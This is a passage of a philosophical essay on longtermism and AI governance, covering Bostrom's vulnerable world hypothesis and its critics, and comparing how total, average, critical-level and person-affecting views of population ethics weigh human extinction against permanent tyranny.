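Bostrom therefore does not recommend the Panopticon, but some of what he writes goes further than neutral analysis. Even if surveillance made totalitarianism more likely, he says, that risk "might be worth accepting" for the ability to stop threats such as easy nukes. The hypothesis does not require global governance to come about by legitimate means, and a single superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would be enough. He also says that if one person could kill billions with a virus, a country that refused to monitor its citizens out of respect for their privacy would be a "delinquent member of the international community".

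Bostrom's argument about timing matters most for present policy. He doubts that we could wait until a black ball is in sight to build a surveillance system, because the system would take many years to build and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. He considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism" and that someone might put the system to full use.

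At this point, a claim about what we should do if a dangerous invention appears becomes a reason to act before anyone knows whether one will. A government could use that reason at any time, because it would apply even when no threat was visible. This gives critics better grounds to fear unlimited control than the Panopticon does, which Bostrom offers as an illustration.

### Hanson's doubts about the danger

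The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom's paper in a November 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He objects to Bostrom setting aside the drawbacks of stronger governance as well known. He argues that if Bostrom looks for unappreciated benefits, someone should look just as hard for unappreciated harms.

Hanson also doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive, and says he has yet to see data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs or hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles are about equally lethal per dollar. A commenter objected that a thief who steals a bomb does not pay what it cost to build.

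These observations are a reason to doubt that Bostrom's first type of vulnerability is already developing. They are weaker evidence about a sudden discovery, because people could not have predicted easy nukes from the history of explosives. The observations also predate today's AI systems.

Hanson worries more generally that extreme cases make bad law. He suspects that it may be very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that calls for more government against an unlikely disaster that calls for less. If so, officials may act on whichever they find easier to imagine. He tentatively concludes that we should improve governance, to get more of its benefits with fewer of its drawbacks.

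### Torres and Crary on present harm

Émile Torres, a former longtermist who became a critic of the movement, argued in essays published in 2021 that the promise of an enormous future can excuse almost any harm in the present. Torres borrows an example from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in which the head of the CIA tells the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of success. Nobody knows who or where the lunatic is, and the president must decide whether to destroy Germany with nuclear weapons.

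On the cautious estimate of the future population, removing that risk would again save 100 million expected lives. Germany has about 84 million inhabitants, so the attack would save more expected lives than it would take. A longtermist can answer that this calculation leaves out the chance of starting a wider nuclear war, which would surely exceed one in a million. That is a good reason not to attack, but it is the wrong kind of reason, because most people think the president must not kill 84 million innocent people for a one-in-a-million chance, whatever the side effects.

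Torres has shown where the reasoning can lead if nothing else constrains it. Whether longtermists reason this way is a separate question, and much of Torres's evidence comes from their writing about hypothetical cases or abstract priorities, not from policies they have carried out.

The philosopher Alice Crary makes a different complaint in *The Toxic Ideology of Longtermism* (2023). She argues that longtermists draw attention away from present misery and fail to examine the economic structures that produce it. She is mainly accusing them of neglect, so her criticism would apply even to a longtermist who never coerced anybody. It gives no reason to leave AI companies alone, and someone who shares her concern about economic power might well want to regulate them more.

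### Thiel and Andreessen on world government

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analytics company Palantir, worries that fear of catastrophe will lead people to accept a world state. He discussed Bostrom's paper in an interview that the Hoover Institution recorded in October 2024. Thiel began with two early twentieth-century stories in which the Antichrist, the false saviour of Christian prophecy, takes over the world. He thought that neither author had explained how, and that the invention of nuclear weapons supplied the answer. In his view, people would not choose a global surveillance state for its own sake but might accept one if they were frightened enough, so the Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about Armageddon.

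Most of Thiel's argument does not depend on his theology. He expects that rules against global dangers would concentrate power at the top, and that stopping people from programming dangerous AI would require someone to monitor "every keystroke everywhere". A world state would also have no rival to check it, and its citizens would have no other country to move to. He compares it to an East Germany that nobody could escape. Thiel accepts that some technologies are dangerous, but thinks giving them up would be more dangerous, because people in an economy without growth would fight over a fixed amount of wealth and become easier to rule by force.

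*Voyages to the End of the World* (2025), which Thiel wrote with Sam Wolfe for *First Things*, illustrates the idea with history and fiction. The 1946 propaganda film *One World or None* presented international control of atomic energy as a matter of life or death. In the comic *Watchmen*, a billionaire fakes an alien attack that kills millions of people in New York, and the United States and the Soviet Union respond by forming a world government. Thiel and Wolfe hope for a third way between world government and destruction, but do not say what it would be.

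The Cold War counts against Thiel's explanation of how a world state would arise. People feared nuclear war for decades, with good reason, but no world state followed. Bostrom, by contrast, complains that governments in that period could not even agree to get rid of most of their warheads. They did agree on treaties that helped limit the number of nuclear powers to nine, which looks rather like the third way Thiel wants.

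Thiel has better evidence that fear can expand the powers of individual states. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* reports that in his 2025 lectures he complained that it had become difficult to hide money since the Patriot Act, which the US passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Financial monitoring under that law has continued long after the emergency that led to it.

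He also told the Hoover Institution interviewer that we should worry more about a world state than about Armageddon, because nobody else worries about a world state. Neglect is a good reason to study a danger, but it does not make the danger more likely.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, reached a similar conclusion from a practical argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He wrote that because AI consists of mathematics and code that anyone can learn from free courses, stopping its spread would take a world government with control over all computers. In his view, such a government would be so oppressive that no society worth protecting would remain.

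Andreessen's objection exaggerates what it would take to restrict the most advanced systems, whose developers need huge numbers of specialised chips in large data centres. Inspectors could watch those sites without watching everyone's laptop. But if better methods let developers train equally dangerous models with fewer chips each year, a ban would have to cover smaller and smaller computers to remain effective. The objection is therefore much stronger against a permanent ban than against a short pause.

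### Arguments from motive

In his 2025 lectures, Reason reported, Thiel called Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for world government to stop science. Gizmodo noted that Thiel had once funded Yudkowsky. The charge is wrong about Bostrom's paper, in which he calls a general halt to research a non-starter and presents surveillance and global governance as ways to make it safe for science to continue.

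Fortune (2026) reported that Thiel repeated his warning behind closed doors in Paris. He and Wolfe followed with a second essay in July 2026. Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) shows that much of it concerns the Catholic Church. Thiel argues that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living at the end of time, and likens the theologian Hans Küng's search for an ethic that all religions could share to the Antichrist's promise of peace.

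Thiel's remarks at a festival in Aspen that June were more relevant to AI policy. The National Catholic Reporter recounts that he accused Pope Leo XIV of working for the Chinese Communists by calling for AI regulation. He argued that the appeal might influence American politicians but probably not Chinese ones. Apart from the insult, this is a reasonable objection to restrictions that bind only one side. The obvious solution would be an agreement that binds both countries, but that is the kind of global rule Thiel distrusts.

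Thiel has a financial interest in the outcome, since Palantir depends on light oversight of surveillance technology and he was an early backer of dozens of AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, points out that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate him. Lichtenberg allows that Thiel's religious views may be sincere, but objects that they close off debate, because nobody can discuss a particular rule in good faith if regulators are serving the Antichrist.

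Andreessen, whose firm invests heavily in AI, compared advocates of AI regulation to the supporters of Prohibition, who included sincere Baptists as well as bootleggers hoping to profit from the ban. In his view, some AI executives are like the bootleggers because they want rules that keep out new competitors.

These interests are good reasons to check each side's claims, but they do not show whether the claims are true. A world state could be dangerous even if the people warning about it would lose money under regulation.

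### Rights as a limit

Prominent longtermists deny that a good enough end permits any means. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill urges readers to respect moral limits such as the prohibition on harming others, even in the rare cases where breaking them would make the long-term future better. He adds that calculations that favour a harmful act are almost never correct in practice. Ord warns in *The Precipice* that people who believe the stakes are immense may feel free to do whatever it takes, and that one person acting without integrity could damage the whole cause. He also advises against regulating too early.

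MacAskill's point about faulty calculations is sensible, but it would stop being persuasive if someone produced a calculation that seemed reliable. His appeal to moral limits is a firmer safeguard, as is the exception he and Greaves make for serious side-constraints in their claim about what we ought to do. How much protection these offer depends on whether the limits can ever be overridden.

Many philosophers think that rights can be overridden when enough lives are at stake. They hold that it is wrong to imprison an innocent person to prevent a few deaths, but that it may be permissible to prevent a very large number. Suppose the threshold is a million lives, and that 100 trillion people will live in the future if humanity avoids extinction. A policy that reduces the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save 100 million lives in expectation, which is a hundred times the threshold.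 Rights with such a threshold would offer almost no protection against a government that accepted this calculation.

One solution is to count only the people who are alive now. The same policy would then save about 8,000 expected lives, far below the threshold. Another is to count only harms that are reasonably likely, so that tiny chances of enormous losses cannot override anyone's rights. A third is to treat the most important rights as absolute, but this would forbid imprisoning one innocent person even if doing so were certain to save billions. A longtermist who says that rights limit the pursuit of a better future needs to choose one of these answers or offer another.

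Rights can also count in favour of restrictions. People have a right not to be killed, and the state may stop a factory from storing explosives next to a school before any explosion happens. A company has no obvious right to release a model that puts other people's lives in serious danger. A licensing rule would mainly burden those who create the risk, unlike a freedom tag, which would burden billions of people who threaten nobody.

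Bostrom predicts that, if easily made nuclear weapons had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Someone who believes in rights can agree with the prediction and still deny that public support would make the policy just. A strict utilitarian can object only that the policy might do more harm than good.

### Tyranny as an existential catastrophe

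Longtermists can also reply that their view gives them a reason to fear excessive control. A permanent world tyranny would be an existential catastrophe and would take away the freedom of people not yet born. Ord includes such a world in his account of existential risk. Bostrom warns that if a pernicious ideology captured a world government, it might be "game over for political progress", since the rulers might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Bostrom and Thiel agree that a world state could be disastrous, but differ over how to weigh that danger against others.

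Suppose that a permanent tyranny would be exactly as bad as extinction, and that a proposed surveillance system has no other costs. The system would then be worth building if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than it raised the risk of permanent tyranny. The size of the future doesn't affect this comparison, because a larger future makes both outcomes worse by the same proportion.

If the system reduced the risk of extinction by one in 1,000 and raised the risk of tyranny by one in 2,000, the net benefit on the cautious estimate would be

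10¹⁴ × (1/1,000 − 1/2,000) = 5 × 10¹⁰,

or 50 billion lives. If tyranny were only half as bad as extinction, the system would be worth building so long as it raised the risk of tyranny by less than one in 500. If tyranny were worse than extinction, the acceptable risk would be smaller. In every version, the longtermist is weighing one risk against another, and no degree of control is ruled out in advance. Bostrom himself reasons this way when he suggests that a well-intentioned surveillance project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism, by pre-empting a worse project begun in a crisis.

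A temporary tyranny would count for very little in the same calculation. On the cautious estimate, one century contains one ten-thousandth of the future. Even if a worldwide dictatorship made every life in that century worthless, someone who cared only about the total would accept it to reduce the risk of extinction by slightly more than one in ten thousand, provided the dictatorship was certain to end. The people living under it would need some other protection, such as rights that do not depend on the total.

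A longtermist who counts tyranny as a catastrophe has reason to prefer rules that are narrow and easy to repeal, and systems that no single authority can control. Bostrom mentions one such design, "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before a surveillance system can operate, and each official sees only the information the task requires. He admits it is uncertain whether this would work in practice.

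It also gives longtermists a reason to restrict governments as well as companies. A ban that stopped private developers but let security services build an AI police force could reduce one existential risk while increasing another.

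## What human extinction would cost on different views of population ethics

Everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but views differ on the people who would have lived later. On some views their absence is by far the greatest part of the loss, and on others it is no loss at all. These views belong to population ethics, the study of how to judge choices that affect who will exist and how many. They also differ over lock-in, because a permanent tyranny might contain as many people as a free future would.

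### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He thought the last 1 per cent of deaths mattered far more than the first 99. If the whole of possible human history were a day, he wrote, what has happened so far would take up only a fraction of a second, and extinction would prevent the rest.

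Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would object to the vast reduction in the possible sum of happiness. Others see little value in that sum but care about science, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would agree because the highest achievements of these kinds probably lie in the future. A person can therefore accept Parfit's verdict without believing that more happy people make a better world.

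Most people do not accept it without prompting. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put the comparison to British participants, with 80 per cent in place of 99. Of those who ranked extinction as the worst outcome and no catastrophe as the best, only 23 per cent thought the step from 80 to 100 per cent was worse than the step from zero to 80. The figure rose to 47 per cent when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and to 50 per cent when the researchers asked participants to consider the long-term consequences. It reached 77 per cent when they described a long future better than today in every way. In an American sample, the same description raised the figure from 19 to 67 per cent.

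Many people, then, seem to overlook the future rather than dismiss it. But participants also read in the description of utopia that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so we can't tell from their answers whether they were mourning lost happiness or lost achievements. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that about two-thirds of American participants and 70 per cent of Chinese participants thought extinction within a century would be bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations.

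### The total view

The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of wellbeing they contain, which gives extinction two costs. Suppose that it kills 8 billion people who would each have lived another 40 years. They lose

8 × 10⁹ × 40 = 3.2 × 10¹¹ life-years.

On the cautious estimate of 10¹⁴ future people, and with 70 years for each of them, extinction also prevents

10¹⁴ × 70 = 7 × 10¹⁵ life-years.

That is about 22,000 times as many. On this view, the deaths of everyone alive are a rounding error in the cost of extinction.

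The sum assumes that future lives would be good on the whole. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that Parfit himself wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more people, and Todd May takes seriously the idea that extinction would be desirable because of the torment we inflict on animals. Anyone who holds the total view and expects suffering to outweigh happiness has a reason to welcome extinction.

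We can measure the loss from a lock-in on a wellbeing scale where 100 is a wonderful life and 0 is a life neither good nor bad for the person living it. Suppose 10¹⁴ people would average 60 in a free future and 20 under a permanent tyranny. Leaving present people aside, extinction would lose 6 × 10¹⁵ units of wellbeing and the tyranny would lose 4 × 10¹⁵, or two-thirds as much. If life under the tyranny averaged −20, the loss would be 8 × 10¹⁵, and extinction would be less bad.

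The best-known objection to the total view is that it leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, which most people find very hard to believe. If ten billion people all lived as well as the luckiest people today, the total view implies that some much larger population would be better, even if its members' lives were barely worth living. On the scale above, ten billion lives at 100 add up to 10¹² units, so more than a trillion lives at 1 would be better.

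It is also hard to avoid. Parfit's mere addition paradox starts with a billion people at 100. The first step adds another billion at 50, who live on a continent that nobody else knows about. Their lives are worth living and they affect no one, so it seems strange to say that their existence makes things worse. The second step replaces both groups with two billion people at 80, which looks like an improvement because the total is higher and everyone is equal. Someone who accepts both steps has exchanged a smaller, happier population for a larger, less happy one, and repeating the steps leads towards the trillion lives at 1. Parfit admitted that he had not solved the paradox.

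Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, describes a related problem that bears more directly on policy. Suppose that everyone alive today would have a wonderful life, and that we could all make our lives barely worth living in exchange for a slightly better chance that humanity survives to produce 10¹⁷ wonderful lives. On the total view combined with expected value, we must make the sacrifice if it raises that chance by more than about

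8 × 10⁹ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 8 × 10⁻⁸,

or eight in 100 million. (Thornley gives eight in ten million, but the figures in the example put the threshold ten times lower.)

A supporter of the total view can reply that the view ranks outcomes but does not tell us what we must do. As Thornley notes, someone can hold the total view and still refuse the sacrifice if they deny that we must always bring about the best outcome. This protects present people only if some other principle limits what the state may demand of them.

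### Critical-level and average views

Critical-level views soften the repugnant conclusion by holding that a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing exceeds some level *c* above zero. Each life contributes its wellbeing minus *c*, so adding a life that is worth living but falls below *c* makes the world worse.

If *c* is 30 in the earlier example, the free future, which averages 60, is worth 30 units per life, so the loss from extinction is 3 × 10¹⁵ units instead of 6 × 10¹⁵. The tyranny, at 20, is worth −10 units per life. It is still 4 × 10¹⁵ units worse than the free future, because the critical level cancels out when we compare two futures of the same size. Lock-in is now worse than extinction, even though everyone under the tyranny has a life worth living. If the free future averaged only 25, each of its 10¹⁴ lives would be worth −5 units, and extinction would be better than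 the free future on this view.

Parfit considered a milder version, in which lives below the level have value for the people who live them but add nothing to the value of the outcome. He found that it still had two unattractive implications. First, if one person in every ten billion or so suffered terribly and everyone else had a life worth living just below the level, it would be better if nobody lived at all, because the good lives would add nothing to offset the suffering. Second, it leads to a weaker form of the repugnant conclusion, since enough lives slightly above the level can outweigh ten billion excellent ones. Raising the level makes the second implication easier to accept but the first harder.

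Another view ranks outcomes by average wellbeing instead of the total. Extinction is then bad only if later people would have raised the average, but a lock-in would be a disaster, because future people could greatly outnumber everyone who has lived so far and would largely determine the average. Parfit thought the average view absurd because of its other implications. Whether a couple should have a child would depend partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. If the French were the happiest people on Earth, it would be better if every other nation died out, even if the French became slightly worse off as a result. And if most people lived in torment, it would be good to create more tormented people who suffered slightly less.

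### Person-affecting views

Thornley asks where to give $4,500. One option is a charity that would use it to save a child from malaria, giving the child another 70 years of life. Another is a group working to prevent nuclear war, which would use it to raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). If survival would lead to 10¹⁷ further lives, the second donation adds ten expected lives, or 700 years of life. Many people would still choose to save the child, who exists now and will suffer if nobody helps.

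Person-affecting views make sense of that choice because, on these views, adding happy people is not an improvement in itself. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the idea in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Ordinary opinion is also close to neutral. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is the midpoint.

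The slogan rests on two more basic claims. The first is that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. The second is that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, because a person who never exists cannot be worse off.

Philosophers disagree about whose wellbeing counts. Presentists count only people who exist now. Necessitarians count everyone who will exist whatever we choose, including some children who will be born soon. On both views, the harm of extinction is close to the 3.2 × 10¹¹ life-years that living people would lose. This is still far worse than any war in history. But the harm is no greater if humanity could otherwise have lasted another million years, and a painless extinction through falling births would do very little harm.

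Thornley reports an example that makes this hard to accept. The present generation will have wonderful lives whatever happens. Countless wonderful lives will follow if one person endures the small pain of scratching a finger, but otherwise nobody will live after the present generation. On strict person-affecting views, that person must not scratch the finger, because the pain harms someone who exists and no existing person gains. On more lenient views, scratching is permissible but not required.

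### The asymmetry

Most defenders of person-affecting views hold that we have a reason not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy ones. They accept this asymmetry because if the wellbeing of possible people did not matter at all, there would be no reason to avoid creating someone who would live in agony, a conclusion few people believe.

On the asymmetry, extinction could have a benefit. If one in every thousand of 10¹⁴ future lives were miserable, extinction would prevent 10¹¹ miserable lives, more than twelve times the number of people alive today. Someone who counted those lives and gave no weight to the happy ones might conclude that extinction was for the best. Some versions of the asymmetry avoid this result by allowing happy lives to offset miserable ones without implying a duty to create happy lives, so it is permissible to continue the human race even though some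 people will suffer. Mogensen has argued separately that the asymmetry does not support anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have children.

A lock-in is much worse by the same standard if it contains widespread misery. A permanent tyranny that tortured 10¹⁴ people would be about as bad as it is on the total view. If its subjects instead had dull lives just worth living, the asymmetry alone would give no reason to prevent it.

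### The non-identity problem

*The Non-Identity Problem*, a chapter of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, raises a difficulty for the claim that the dull tyranny wrongs its future subjects because they could have been free. Each of us comes from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived at another time, their child would have been someone else. Any policy that changes daily life on a large scale changes who meets and when they have children, so after a few generations almost nobody alive would have existed under a different policy.

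Parfit's essay *The Further Future* describes a community choosing between two energy policies. Both are safe for two centuries, but the riskier one raises living standards a little over that time. The community chooses it, and two centuries later a catastrophe kills and injures thousands of people. Those people would never have existed under the safe policy. If their lives were worth living until the catastrophe, the choice was worse for none of them. By contrast, leaving a man-trap on one's land that maims a five-year-old ten years later is worse for that child, who would have existed anyway.

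Parfit was sure that choosing the risky policy was wrong but could not explain why. He found the problem so disturbing that he wanted philosophers to conceal it, if possible, from officials deciding about nuclear energy. He thought those officials would be more likely to choose well if they kept believing that a risky policy harms its future victims.

The same reasoning applies if a government uses AI to establish a permanent dictatorship in 2040. By 2200, its subjects will be different people from those who would have lived in a free world. As long as their lives are worth living, the dictatorship has not made them worse off, because without it they would not have existed. On a person-affecting view that compares how each person fares only with how that person would otherwise have fared, one can condemn what the dictator does to people alive in 2040 and to the few later people who would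 have existed anyway. But one cannot condemn everyone else's loss of freedom on the ground that it makes them worse off.

Some philosophers repair the view by pairing people in one future with different people in the other. Thornley calls such views wide, and calls views that only compare how the same person fares in each future narrow. If we can create either a healthy child with a wellbeing of 100 or a different, unhealthy child with a wellbeing of 1, a narrow view permits either choice, while a wide view requires us to create the healthy child.

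This distinction matters greatly for lock-in, because a wide view pairs the subjects of the dictatorship with the citizens of the free world. If both worlds contain 10¹⁴ people, with averages of 20 and 60, the loss under the dictatorship is 4 × 10¹⁵ units, the same as on the total view. Extinction leaves nobody to pair with the people who would have lived, so their absence still counts as no loss. The comparison depends on the dictatorship having a large population, which Greaves and MacAskill think likely. Rulers who want to build grand temples or do research could use a huge workforce, and some might want many followers for their own sake.

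Wide views are hard to reconcile with the claim that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone, since the healthy child does not gain from existing in place of the unhealthy one.

### Thornley's fission cases

Thornley argues that person-affecting views have fewer advantages than they seem to. Thornley imagines surgeons dividing Anna's brain and putting each half into a replica of her body. This produces two people, Lefty and Righty, who both have all her memories and character. The numbers below show the wellbeing in each part of a life.

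| Option | Anna | Lefty | Righty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 80 | Never exists | Never exists |
| Split A | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Split B | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Split C | 10 | 60 | 60 |

In split A, Anna's life is worth 70 before the operation and then continues in two wonderful branches. This seems far better for her than a single life worth 80. But if Lefty and Righty count as extra people, and their good lives give us no reason to create them, only Anna's drop from 80 to 70 matters. A strict person-affecting view then forbids an operation that appears to be good for everyone involved.

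If we instead give Lefty and Righty half weight, split C is worth 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, which is less than 80, so we should still leave Anna alone. Thornley thinks this is wrong too. If only Lefty existed in split B, Anna would go on to a branch worth 90, which seems better for her than not splitting, and it is hard to see how Righty's existence could harm her. Split C is better than split B, because it is more equal and contains more wellbeing. So on this view we should reject what is best for Anna, even though the view is supposed to be based on concern for how people fare.

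The last option is to count Lefty and Righty fully, but this brings back the familiar problems of the total view. It would be better to split everyone into enough branches, each with a life barely worth living, than to leave them whole with wonderful lives. And if humans reproduced by splitting, as amoebae do, the present generation would again have to ruin their lives for a tiny chance of a populous future. Thornley concludes that if these results are as hard to believe as the original ones, the trouble does not come from counting possible people.

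A defender can answer that Anna, when she splits, has a personal stake in what happens to Lefty and Righty, whereas nobody alive has such a stake in strangers who may never exist. If she gives up comfort now for her later branches, she is making an investment rather than a sacrifice for others. Thornley replies that self-interest makes little difference when she must give up an enormous amount for a tiny chance of any return, but admits to having no further argument for this. The fission cases therefore seem strongest against people who reject the total view only because it demands so much, and weaker against those who think that creating a person is different from helping one.

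### Wilkinson's impossibility results

Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, argues against the broader view that longtermism is false on moral grounds alone, however large the future is and however much we can affect it. Many people who hold this view will also want to say that a great future with an okay present can never be better than a great present with an okay future. Wilkinson shows that this claim conflicts with several sets of plausible principles.

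One of the proofs needs only a single present person and two future people. In the table, 1 is a great life and 0 is an okay one. C and D are different people from A and B because improving the future changes who is born.

| Outcome | Present person | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great present | 1 | 0 | 0 | Never exists | Never exists |
| Great future | 0 | Never exists | Never exists | 1 | 1 |
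| Rearranged | 1 | 1 | 0 | Never exists | Never exists |

The rearranged outcome has two great lives and one okay life, just like the great future, so the two are equally good if it does not matter who has which life. The rearranged outcome also contains the same people as the great present, with A better off and nobody worse off, so it is better than the great present. The great future is therefore better than the great present too.

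To escape, one must reject at least one of three principles:

- Anonymity: it makes no difference to the value of an outcome which individuals have which lives.
- Same-person Pareto: if two outcomes contain the same people, and one is better for some of them and worse for none, it is the better outcome.
- Transitivity: if one outcome is at least as good as another, and that one is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third.

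Wilkinson concedes that a critic of longtermism may be happy to reject anonymity, as person-affecting views do. Another proof therefore replaces anonymity with a weaker principle, which says that if two outcomes contain the same number of people, either one is better or they are equally good. Some person-affecting theorists would reject this too and say that outcomes with different people are sometimes incomparable. But then they could not say that it is better to have the healthy child than the unhealthy one, or that the free world is better than the dictatorship.

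A critic could accept that the great future is better and still reject longtermism, because we have only a small chance of bringing it about. Wilkinson assumes that this chance is at most one in 1,000 and shows that the critic must either give up transitivity or accept the timidity that Beckstead and Thomas described about tiny drops in the odds.

The results support preventing a lock-in more strongly than they support preventing extinction. Wilkinson extends them to cases where the better future also has more people, by adding the principle that one more extremely happy person does not stop an otherwise better outcome from being better. This shows that a larger population is no objection to a better future, but not that a populated future is better than an empty one. Even the smaller future in these comparisons contains more people than are alive now, and the argument depends on the better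 future having higher wellbeing. A critic could accept every principle in the proof above and remain neutral about whether humanity continues.

### In defence of Narveson's slogan

Supporters of the slogan often begin with the claim that couples who decide against having children do not wrong the happy children they could have had, but those who knowingly have a child doomed to agony do something terrible. This example is less decisive than it looks, because people might be free not to have children on the grounds that they have authority over their own bodies and lives, even if each new happy life would make the world better. Similarly, nobody has a duty to give a kidney to a stranger, even though the stranger's life has value.

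A more ambitious defence is that the slogan was never meant to rank every possible population. Someone might devote their efforts to people who exist or certainly will, and consider possible people only as a limit on their choices. They would not create anyone whose life will be miserable, or choose a much worse life for a future child when a better one would require little sacrifice. Most parents reason in roughly this way. The defence avoids many of the puzzle cases because it isn't meant to resolve them. It is also less useful to governments, whose decisions about AI may determine what kind of life trillions of people have and cannot be based on a rule about choices that require little sacrifice.

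In a 2020 article, the philosopher Johann Frick gave the slogan a deeper basis by comparing our reasons to make people happy with our reasons to keep promises. We should keep the promises we make, but we have no reason to make extra promises just so that we can keep them. In the same way, we should make people's lives go well if they exist, but we have no reason to create them for that purpose. Creating someone who is bound to be miserable is like making a promise that one is bound to break.

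The comparison explains the asymmetry, but on its own it permits the person in the example to let humanity end. In a 2017 article on the survival of humanity, Frick argues that humanity is valuable in its own right and that we should preserve it for that reason, as we might preserve a great work of art or a species. Mogensen groups this view with the conservatism of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who stressed the importance of keeping valuable things that already exist.

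On Frick's account, extinction is a grave loss beyond the deaths it involves, but the loss does not grow in proportion to the number of happy future lives it prevents. Ten billion people might keep humanity going as well as ten trillion would. The account therefore gives us a reason to prevent extinction without treating a one-in-a-million reduction in risk as equivalent to saving 100 million lives. It also gives less support to handing the world over to AI. Mogensen expects those who want to conserve humanity to care about mental and physical similarity to present people, so a civilisation of machines unlike us would not make up for the loss.

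### Longtermist reasons without the total view

Rejecting the total view removes the argument that trillions of missing lives make extinction the worst thing that could happen, but it leaves the question of how well future people will live if they exist. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper explains that extinction is "not so bad" on a person-affecting view, but that there are other ways to improve the far future. Preventing a permanent tyranny is one of them. Southan makes the related point in a *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'* (2022) that longtermists can aim to improve lives instead, which avoids the controversial claim that it is good to add them. Because of the non-identity problem, this approach works on only some person-affecting views, since narrow views give no weight to an improvement that also changes who exists.

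A less extreme departure from the total view may hardly change the conclusion. If we give possible people 1 per cent of the weight of living people, the 7 × 10¹⁵ life-years that extinction prevents count as 7 × 10¹³, still more than 200 times what living people would lose. The two losses would be equal only if we reduced the weight to about 1/22,000. It is common sense that helping the living matters more than creating new people, but not that it matters 22,000 times as much.

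Other departures make a greater difference. Presentists and narrow necessitarians who also reject the asymmetry have almost no longtermist reasons, and Frick's reason to preserve humanity is real but limited. People who hold these views can still support rules on AI to protect people alive now.

In the table, an "astronomical" reason to prevent extinction is one that grows with the size of the future population. A "large" reason does not grow in this way, though it may still concern billions of deaths.

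| View | Reason to prevent extinction | Reason to prevent a bad lock-in | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Astronomical, if future lives are good on the whole | Astronomical, and greater than for extinction if lives are worse than nothing | Both |
| Critical-level view | Astronomical, if future lives average above the level; otherwise the future counts in favour of extinction | Astronomical | Both, or only lock-in |
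| Average view | Depends on whether future people would raise the average | Astronomical | Lock-in, and sometimes extinction |
| Only present people count | Large | Large, for harm within their lifetimes | Both, but only for the sake of the living |
| Only people who will exist anyway count (narrow) | Large | Large, for harm to people alive now or born soon | Both, but only for their sake |
| The same view with pairing (wide) | Large | Astronomical, if the tyranny has a large population | Mainly lock-in |
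| Narrow view with the asymmetry | Large, but the prevention of miserable lives may outweigh it | Astronomical if lives are miserable; otherwise large | Mainly a miserable lock-in |
| Humanity is worth conserving (Frick, Cohen) | Large, and more than the deaths alone | Depends on whether the tyranny destroys what is valuable about humanity | Extinction, and sometimes lock-in |

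## Whether the freedom of future people can limit ours

We can use a view of population ethics to judge how bad extinction or a lasting tyranny would be, but not to decide whether the state may use force to prevent them. Liberals, who give individual freedom great weight, want a separate justification for using force. Many start from the harm principle, which the English philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). Under this principle, the state may restrict an adult's freedom against their will only to prevent harm to others.

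Mill thought harm to others was necessary to justify state interference, but not sufficient. Someone who wins a job in a competitive examination leaves the other candidates worse off, yet Mill saw no reason for the state to intervene. He did let the state act before harm occurs. Because poisons have innocent uses, for example, he opposed rules that would keep them from honest buyers, but he accepted warning labels and a register of who bought what. The nearest equivalents for AI are duties to disclose and test. But Mill's register works because the police can catch a poisoner afterwards, which helps little if the first misuse of AI could kill millions.

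### Emissions, tyranny and extinction

The harm principle clearly covers greenhouse gas emissions that injure people alive today, but it is less clear how the principle applies to people born centuries from now. Barrett and Schmidt note that 20 to 35 per cent of the carbon dioxide we emit today may stay in the atmosphere for thousands of years. But our emissions will not make most of the people born then worse off, because of the non-identity problem.

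Liberals can reply that an act can harm people without making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Barrett and Schmidt describe two accounts that allow this. On the first, we wrong future people if we bring them into existence below a decent minimum, or in conditions that violate their rights. On the second, we have duties to whoever fills a certain role, so a builder who puts up an unsafe school wrongs its future pupils even though nobody knows yet who they will be.

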